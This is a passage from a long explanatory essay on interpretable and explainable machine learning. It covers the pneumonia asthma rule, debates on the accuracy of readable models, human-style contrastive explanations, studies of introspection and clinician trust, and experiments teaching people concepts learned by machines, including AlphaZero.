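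*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model with pair terms that predicts which pneumonia patients will die, using records of 14,199 patients. The model's curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, so being young lowers the risk by the same amount at all those ages. The curve climbs slowly until 66 and then quickly, crossing zero at about 70. It reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, then levels off. The model adds its terms to a starting value of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. If all the other terms cancel out, a patient's risk is about 8% at age 40 and 14% at 86.

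A careful reader will notice oddities in the curve. Risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's activity and health insurance. It jumps again at 86, which may be because doctors treat patients differently at that age, or may just be chance. After 100 the risk appears to fall, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the data including very few patients that old.

### The asthma rule

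These pneumonia records had a history. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals admit high-risk pneumonia patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

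Another program in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, even though they had been surviving because of hospital treatment.

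The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to fix that one fault, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but could not tell what other faults it had. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get urgent treatment, so the network might have learned to send them home too. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

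The additive model found the pattern again twenty years later. This time it was one of 56 terms, and an expert could set it to zero or redraw it without changing the others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed either of them. Using the additive model would not have made the hospital's predictions less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

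The asthma term accurately described the data and was wrong only for deciding whom to treat. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers. Finding the problem also took a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would have been just as visible, but probably nobody would have questioned it.

A post-hoc method such as SHAP might also have exposed the asthma pattern. Rudin accepts this for a similar case, in which a network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. The readable model still has an advantage once the pattern is found, because the doctor sees the same term the model uses, and changing that term changes the model.

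### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her theoretical argument starts from the fact that limited data often can't show which model is best. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, and one predicts 800 correctly and the other 808. The difference could easily be luck, and many other models may do about as well. Rudin calls these nearly equal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

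Rudin offers this as a conjecture and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. The argument also implies that if many models fit equally well using different features, reading one of them shows how the bank decides, but not what makes people default.

Rudin's practical evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead, found no loss of accuracy, and won a prize.

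Larger and newer comparisons are less favourable. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 datasets that rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the scale: a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about 91% of datasets, and a standard random forest scores 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published ratings for 99 methods, including these:

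| Method | Readable? | All datasets | Predicting a category | Predicting a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 1,027 | 397 |

XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, should have a small advantage over EBM when the target is a category, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", beating it on about 60% of those datasets. When the target is a quantity, such as a price, XGBoost should win about 86% of the time. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, trained in advance on many other tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. It should beat EBM on nearly 99% of all the datasets.

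Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so TabArena also measures how far each method's error is from that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 21% lower than EBM's and 18% lower than XGBoost's. Choosing EBM over XGBoost therefore raises error only a little, but choosing it over the best foundation models raises error a good deal. The leading method's Elo lead over the best version of EBM grew from 277 points when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark to 703 points in the 2026 ratings.

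The size of the loss depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together, but stay competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were clearly the best at predicting quantities. Most of the methods overlapped in performance on yes-or-no predictions, so a bank might lose little by using a short decision tree instead of EBM. The methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

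These results are consistent with Rudin's claim that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but her broader claim that there is often no significant difference on tabular data looks out of date. She has a good reply, which is that benchmarks fix the data in advance and so don't measure the benefit of finding faults by reading a model. Her team's largest gains in New York came from finding such faults. A fault can even raise a model's score, as the asthma rule would have done in a test on the pneumonia records.

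Rudin also proposed that companies selling black-box models for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would be useful whether or not readable models are as accurate on average, since a hospital or court could compare the two for its own task. Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company would struggle to make money from a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

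### Long models, obscure features and language

Additive models, like decision trees, can grow too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmissions. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each affects a given patient's prediction. Usually fewer than 100 matter. For a patient with a 93% chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. Such a list resembles a feature attribution, except that the model adds up these same numbers to make its prediction. But a doctor who reads only these lists will not notice a mistake in a term that rarely reaches the top.

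Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how the length of a set of rules affects the reader. They recruited 600 people online to check whether a recommendation of food or medicine for an imaginary alien followed from the rules. Each extra line added three to four seconds. Rules that defined a new concept for use in later rules slowed people down even more. Accuracy hardly changed, but the longest sets had only ten lines, and the analysis left out everyone who failed the practice questions. Following rules is also easier than noticing that they are wrong, which a later section discusses using an experiment on apartment prices.

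Single terms can be hard to read too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in models such as EBM are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike instead gives every pair term the shape of one smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with pair terms.

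Another objection is that a clear curve doesn't help if the reader misunderstands the feature. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. A doctor who didn't know this would misread the curve. But Caruana and colleagues discovered the coding because the curve looked strange.

The problem is worse when the computer forms the features itself. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that beat standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested and performed nearly as well as black-box models. But its explanations use features the network formed, so someone first has to work out what each one means.

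For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks. During training, a prototype network picks out parts of the training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new bird by adding up how closely parts of the picture resemble these examples. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from, and the comparisons are part of the computation. A person can see that the network matched two heads, but it is harder to tell whether it matched them by colour, shape or something in the background, because a neural network produces the measure of similarity.

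Language is the hardest case for Rudin's position. Her examples of readable models that match black boxes come from tables and images, and no rule list or additive model can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. The Rashomon argument offers little help, because even if many language models are equally good, every one of them may need billions of trained numbers. A bank could still use an additive model to decide on a loan and a language model to write the letter, as long as the facts that matter fit into a table. But when a decision depends on reading a patient's notes or a witness statement, nobody has yet built a readable model that matches a language model.

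## Explaining the way people explain to each other

Post-hoc methods and readable models both describe what a computer did with its input. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that explaining a decision requires finding its causes, choosing some of them, and communicating those to a particular person who finds something puzzling. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Researchers in explainable AI had mostly ignored that work and relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. He thought this was likely to fail because the people who know a model best are poor judges of what helps someone who has never seen it.

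Celino (2020), in *Who is this Explanation for?*, similarly distinguishes "machine explanations", which describe how a model gets from input to output, from "human explanations", which contain what a person wants to know before acting on the result.

### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose the credit union adds five more features to its model and the applicant tries again. The average chance of approval is still 50% and hers is still 30%. SHAP divides the 20-point gap like this:

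| Feature | Her record | Share in the decision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | $20,000 | −22 |
| Missed card payments | 2 | −9 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | −6 |
| Amount requested | $6,000 | −3 |
| Income | $30,000 | +12 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | +5 |
| Age of bank account | 11 years | +3 |

She also asks a loan officer why the credit union refused her when it lent to a colleague last month. The colleague started the same job when she did, earns the same and asked to borrow the same amount. The officer might reply, "He owes $5,000 and you owe $20,000. After your other repayments, you wouldn't have enough left each month to pay us."

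The list compares her with the average applicant, whom she never asked about, while the officer compares her with her colleague. Miller considers this the most important difference. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected, which he calls the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unsaid. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but a poor answer to why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

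Knowing the foil makes explaining easier, because the explainer has to give only the differences between the two cases. The officer can skip income and time in the job, which are the same for both borrowers. A program can copy this part of human explanation quite well. If SHAP uses the colleague as its baseline, every feature on which the two agree gets a value of zero. It is harder for a program to find out which comparison the person has in mind, which a human listener picks up from tone and context. Miller suggests that a program could ask, or assume the person wants a comparison with the normal case, such as a typical patient without the disease.

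The officer also gives one reason where the list has seven. People expect this, and they choose the reason partly by how unusual it is, not just by its size. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they mention the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air. The explosion needed both, but every launch has oxygen and few have faulty seals. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a Mr Jones who died when a truck hit his car. Some read that he had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early. A full diagram of that short story has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but when people had to complete a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to undo the unusual event in their version.

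Extra reasons can do harm as well as take up space. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told people how many hours a week a student studied and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assume that anyone who mentions a fact thinks it matters. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. So the applicant might take her debt less seriously when she sees it above six other rows.

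The officer also mentions a cause, whereas "−22" is a share of a number and "people with your debts often default" would be a statistic. In Miller's example, a student asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% will not satisfy her, because she still doesn't know what went wrong in her own paper. Miller thinks truth and likelihood matter, but that the most probable explanation is often not the one people find best.

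Finally, the officer fits the answer to the applicant and leaves out what she already knows, such as that lenders want their money back. In one experiment, people read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. They talked about either George's character or the circumstances of the fight, depending on which the partner didn't already know about. The applicant can also ask a follow-up question, and the officer will remember what he has already told her. Some programs of the early 1990s were designed to attempt this. For example, Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught people complex principles through dialogue, recorded what each user seemed to know and changed its explanations to suit.

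Most of Miller's evidence is about people explaining everyday events and each other's behaviour, so some of it may not apply to a credit model. One study in his review also counts against the advice to keep explanations short. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how true and complete they were. Those given the truest and most complete explanations understood the recommender best, though this took more effort. An applicant with one question is probably better off with the officer's answer, but an engineer looking for faults needs the whole list.

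### What doctors and patients ask for

Research on users comes largely from medicine. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They preferred a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imagined systems. Explainability affected their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy (0.63 against 0.10). But a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64) had effects at least as large, so trust may have little to do with what an explanation contains.

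The explanations doctors want look a lot like the ones Miller describes. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants who wrote their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses, which answers the question "why this disease and not that one?" They disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, and suggested more detail for difficult cases and for less experienced doctors. They also wanted to know how good the system's prediction was, which suggests that Miller's view that probabilities matter little doesn't hold for people who have to act on a result.

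*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* comes close to testing a list of factors against the kind of explanation a person would give. The researchers gave 63 surgeons and physicians three versions of advice on ordering blood before operations. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" was 2.97 for the advice alone, 3.63 with SHAP values added, and 4.08 with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation in words. The third version contained everything in the second, so the increase between them came from the added words, though some of it may reflect a liking for text of any kind.

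Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The original study examined what information people need about systems that support clinical decisions, and the reanalysis examined how each group decides what is relevant. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a result within their existing routine and what to do next, and their needs varied with their role. Many of them learned about a system by experimenting with it. A sample of sixteen people from one country cannot show how common these views are, but the difference matches the one Miller predicted between people who build a model and people who use it.

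Patients may want a different kind of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of AI diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Like a loan applicant, a patient may mainly want to know what would have changed the result.

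People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how well they understand the system. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) collects earlier experiments on counterfactual explanations with conflicting results. In some, people became better at predicting what the system would do but were no more satisfied or confident. In another, they were more satisfied and trusting, although their predictions did not improve.

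### Evidence for and against each option

By 2023 Miller had come to think that explaining recommendations better was often the wrong aim. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never tells you which to choose. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

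Most systems that explain their decisions behave like Bluster, a design that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) labels "recommend and defend". Even their answer to "why A instead of B?" only supports A, so a doctor who suspects that B is right gets no evidence for B. Miller argues that a recommendation also draws people's attention to one option before they have considered the others. They then either accept it too easily or dismiss it, and in many experiments they barely looked at the explanation.

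Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, follows the way experts seem to reach decisions. They notice something that needs explaining, think of a few possible causes, look for evidence about each and settle on one for the time being. He cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then tried to prove it wrong.

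Miller illustrates the design with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. Of seven possible diagnoses, the tool highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then shows that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can do the same for the other two before deciding.

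One way to produce such evidence is to calculate a weight for each clue:

weight = log₂ [ P(clue, if the diagnosis is right) / P(clue, if it is wrong) ]

Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of other lesions. Bleeding then has a weight of log₂(40/10) = +2. If 15% of the carcinomas itch, compared with 30% of the others, itching has a weight of log₂(15/30) = −1. The weights can be added if the two clues are independent both among carcinomas and among other lesions. Here they total +1, so the two clues together double the odds of carcinoma. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system on this principle and found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations, though they were slightly more likely to reject the computer when it was right.

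Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than reading one answer. He therefore recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions, where someone has time to think and will have to answer for the result. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in bulk.

The tool also influences the doctor more than the comparison with Prudence suggests, because the doctor may never consider the correct diagnosis if it isn't among the three the tool highlights. The proposal is meant for the person making the decision, so it would help a loan officer who is still deciding, but it wouldn't answer the applicant's question about her colleague.

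### How well people know their own reasons

If machines are to explain themselves as people do, it matters whether people's explanations are true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own choices. In one experiment, 52 people in a bargain store chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

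In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose lists included "ocean" and "moon" were then about twice as likely to name Tide when the experimenter asked for a brand of detergent. They hardly ever gave the words as a reason, and said instead that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in that situation. These outsiders gave much the same reasons as the participants. If the participants had been able to observe the real cause through introspection, they should have known something that the outsiders did not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common beliefs about why people do things. On this view, people explain their own behavior correctly when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

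The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who inspected the pairs from left to right may really have liked the last one best, so "it looked better" could be a true but incomplete explanation. The researchers also chose trivial decisions and influences that nobody would suspect, which made it hard for people to know their own reasons.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described a more direct test in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed about 13% of the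 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something.

The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could not have been true, such as liking a woman's earrings when the woman they had actually picked wore none. The researchers found no significant difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for genuine choices. This shows that a listener cannot pick out false explanations by how sincere or detailed they sound, much as the applicant could not tell from the bank's letter that it was wrong. It does not show that people's ordinary explanations are false.

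In both experiments, people gave their reasons after choosing. Think-aloud reports, which people give while still working on a task, are a different kind of evidence. But a loan officer who explains last week's refusal is giving reasons after the decision, like the people with the photographs, and may leave out an influence such as the applicant's accent without meaning to deceive.

### Whether machines face a double standard

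John Zerilli and colleagues used findings of this kind to question what people demand of computers. Their *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) starts from the fact that nobody asks a judge or an official to explain what happened in their brain. People accept everyday practical reasons, which mention what the official believed and was trying to achieve. These reasons are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that insisting on knowing the inner workings of a machine that does the same job would be a double standard, and could demand more transparency than is useful. They still want machines to explain their decisions, but in the way people ordinarily do.

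Rudin's demand for readable models sets a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. If a court refused to use a neural network because nobody can trace its arithmetic, it would have to admit that nobody can trace the computation in a judge's brain either.

In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), the philosopher Uwe Peters replies that this comparison overlooks what happens after a person gives a reason. Suppose the officer tells the applicant that nobody who owes more than half their yearly income gets a loan. Other people can now hold the officer to that, and most officers would want to appear consistent. So the reason tends to shape later decisions, even if it described the first one poorly. Running SHAP on the credit union's model doesn't change how the model treats the next applicant.

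A version of the photograph trick by Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2018) supports the idea that reasons bind people. They secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire and showed the answers back to them. People who accepted an altered answer as their own shifted their views towards it, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who also had to argue for the altered answer. The result supports Peters, but uncomfortably, because people were giving reasons for answers the experimenters had planted.

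People can also question an officer, but this doesn't clearly give officers an advantage over models. A manager can ask why another applicant with the same debts got a loan, and a tribunal can demand an answer. But an officer asked what they would have done in a different case can only guess, whereas anyone with access to the credit union's model can run the applicant's record a thousand times, changing one detail each time. A model that nobody retrains will also give the same answer to the same record next month, which most officers couldn't promise to do.

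A lender can supply the commitment that the model lacks. If the credit union writes that it would have lent to her had she owed $12,000, it can also promise to lend once she reduces her debts to that amount, and a court could hold it to the promise. The credit union would then have to make sure that later versions of the model are consistent with that promise. Hospitals do not seem close to such arrangements. The clinicians Mingels and Penders interviewed largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors.

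Zerilli and colleagues are right that people's poor self-knowledge weakens the case for demanding a perfect record of how a machine reached its decision. But an officer can answer for the reasons they give, while someone can answer for a program's reasons only if the organisation behind it arranges this. Until it does, there is a fair case for asking more of the program's description of its decision than of the officer's, because the applicant has nothing else to rely on.

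### More plausible without being more faithful

The loan officer's reply is easier to accept than the table, but each thing that makes it easier to accept can also make it less faithful to the model. It leaves out the missed payments, which lowered the applicant's chance by nine points. It also mentions what she has left at the end of the month, but the model has no feature for this, so it cannot have refused her for that reason. The officer gave a sensible reason why people with large debts default, and the applicant will take it as the reason for the decision.

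Miller notes that an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing might be better for winning trust, even though the person who asked wanted to understand the decision. People's preferences make this problem worse. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms with one disease even when a combination of two was more likely. People also favour explanations that agree with what they already believe. A program that learned to write explanations doctors approve of would probably never have told them that the model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, which was what they most needed to see in the model.

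Some clinicians ask for this kind of agreement. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed doctors and nurses about tools that predict when a patient will get worse. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". The researchers conclude that conflicting explanations are not necessarily a problem if both are consistent with clinicians' reasoning. Accepting such conflicts may help a hospital get a tool into use. But if two explanations of one prediction conflict because one misdescribes the model, a doctor who finds both reasonable has no way to notice. Other participants saw a use for explanations that challenge them, and one said that a plausible explanation would prompt a rethink.

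Fluent language adds to the difficulty. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), people who used an AI tool for skin conditions often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. Vague reasons are harder to disprove because they fit almost any model.

An explanation can be faithful without being a table. The credit union can test the first half of the officer's reply by rerunning the model on the applicant's record with her debt changed to her colleague's $5,000. If her chance rises to 58%, the debt alone was enough to separate the two cases. If removing the missed payments raises it only to 41%, the officer was entitled to leave them out. No run of the model can confirm the sentence about her monthly budget, so the officer should offer it as a reason why the credit union cares about debt, not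 as a description of how the model reached its decision.

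## Teaching people what the machine has learned

The methods so far describe a model's decisions in terms people already have, such as a borrower's debts or the head of a blue jay. Some researchers think this will fail for the most capable systems, whose decisions may depend on patterns that no person has a concept for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) distinguish between knowledge that people and machines share, knowledge only people have and knowledge only machines have. An explanation in familiar terms can cover only the shared knowledge, so people would have to learn something new to understand what only machines have learned.

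One example is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, but it proved exceptionally strong. A player would not learn when to try something similar from a list of the stones that most influenced the move.

The overlap between human and machine concepts can still be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examined a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but many human chess concepts could be recovered from its network.

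### Michie's three grades

Donald Michie, who told the story of Thompson's table, proposed a way to test such teaching in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his three grades of machine learning:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
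- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the training data.

Most machine learning needs to meet only the first grade. The rule list that CORELS produced for Broward County meets the second. Showing that a system meets the third requires an experiment with a comparison group. People learn a good deal from examples alone, so any improvement after they read an explanation may come from the examples.

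*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for AI systems that do scientific research, and that the test should be whether people can correctly use what the machine discovered. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024), covered in a later section, adapts the grades to score conversations between people and language models.

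### Rules that people could not find alone

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on the third grade. They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. A short program of this kind might read:

- X is p of Y if X is p1 of someone who is p1 of Y.
- X is p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
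- X is p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.

Here p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", but the computer has no names for them. The researchers measured understanding with a test modeled on school reading tests. People study the program briefly, then answer questions about it, such as whether John is p of Harry if John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The program's comprehensibility is their average score. In a first experiment, comprehensibility depended on how complex the program was and whether it contained unnamed terms like p1.

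In the second experiment, people failed to learn a concept about relations between things from a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that the computer had learned from examples. So some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to use once explained. This is encouraging for the teaching view, although the computer's knowledge was already in the form of rules. A neural network's knowledge would first have to be extracted.

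### Explanations that make learners worse

Two years later the same group found that a correct explanation can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = (average score with the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying examples alone)

where both scores come from cases that the learners have not seen before. A negative result means that people would have been better off without the explanation.

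The researchers wanted a simple game that nobody had practised, so they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories, and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of noughts and crosses, but the board looks different. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training everyone saw the correct answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

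The program's rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. Your opponent can then block only one of your pairs. This rule takes up two lines of the program. The strategy for winning in three moves takes up five more, the last of which relies on the two-move rule.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is on how much there is to learn. They model a learner as searching through possible sets of rules, and with n rules the number of possibilities is

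mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of terms that can fill it, and j the most conditions a rule can have. With four templates, five terms and two conditions, there are 500 possible single rules, 250,000 possible pairs of rules and about 31 trillion possible sets of five. Past some point, which differs between groups of people, they expect an explanation to do harm.

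The second limit is that an explanation won't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem from scratch. The researchers estimate effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of at each step. Counting pairs saves effort because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply, but it saves none when the position can be won in one move.

The experiments supported both limits. Compared with people who learned from examples alone, people did significantly better with explanations inside the window and significantly worse with explanations outside it. But the first limit is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows where it lies for a new group of learners. The researchers tested it with a theory that participants could not fully recall.

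### Lessons written by language models

In these experiments, people had written the templates that turned the program's rules into sentences, and every new subject takes an expert's time. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models instead. The lesson taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the parts that might be faulty into two equal groups. With eight such parts, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven yields only 0.54.

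The researchers divided 144 people into three groups. One learned by practice with feedback, another also got explanations written by language models, and the third got short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests in three tasks that call for the same strategy. The tasks involved circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

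The experts' explanations did seem to help people who had started well, but the researchers found this only by dividing the participants into subgroups afterwards. The language models' explanations did not help even this group. Yet the three language models that graded the explanations, two of which had also helped write them, scored the model-written ones higher than the hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. The graders gave higher scores for depth and detail, while the experts had stated only the main rule. The models in this trial date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may write better explanations. Testing this will require another trial with people, because the graders' scores did not predict who would learn.

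### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to teach something no one had known. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores how the game might continue. Neither contains written rules.

The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it rejected. As the network processes each board along a line, it produces thousands of internal numbers, which the researchers call z. They looked for a set of weights v, most of them zero, such that

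v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step. The product is a score, so v picks out something that is more present all along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Each v is a candidate concept.

Many candidates were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers collected other positions that fitted it and used some of them to train a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions. They then checked whether the student chose AlphaZero's move more often in the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so part of the gain was general. This test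 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted the basic patterns in each set. Then they tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of these patterns:

novelty = (error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero's patterns)

The researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games, no matter how many patterns they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

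### Four grandmasters

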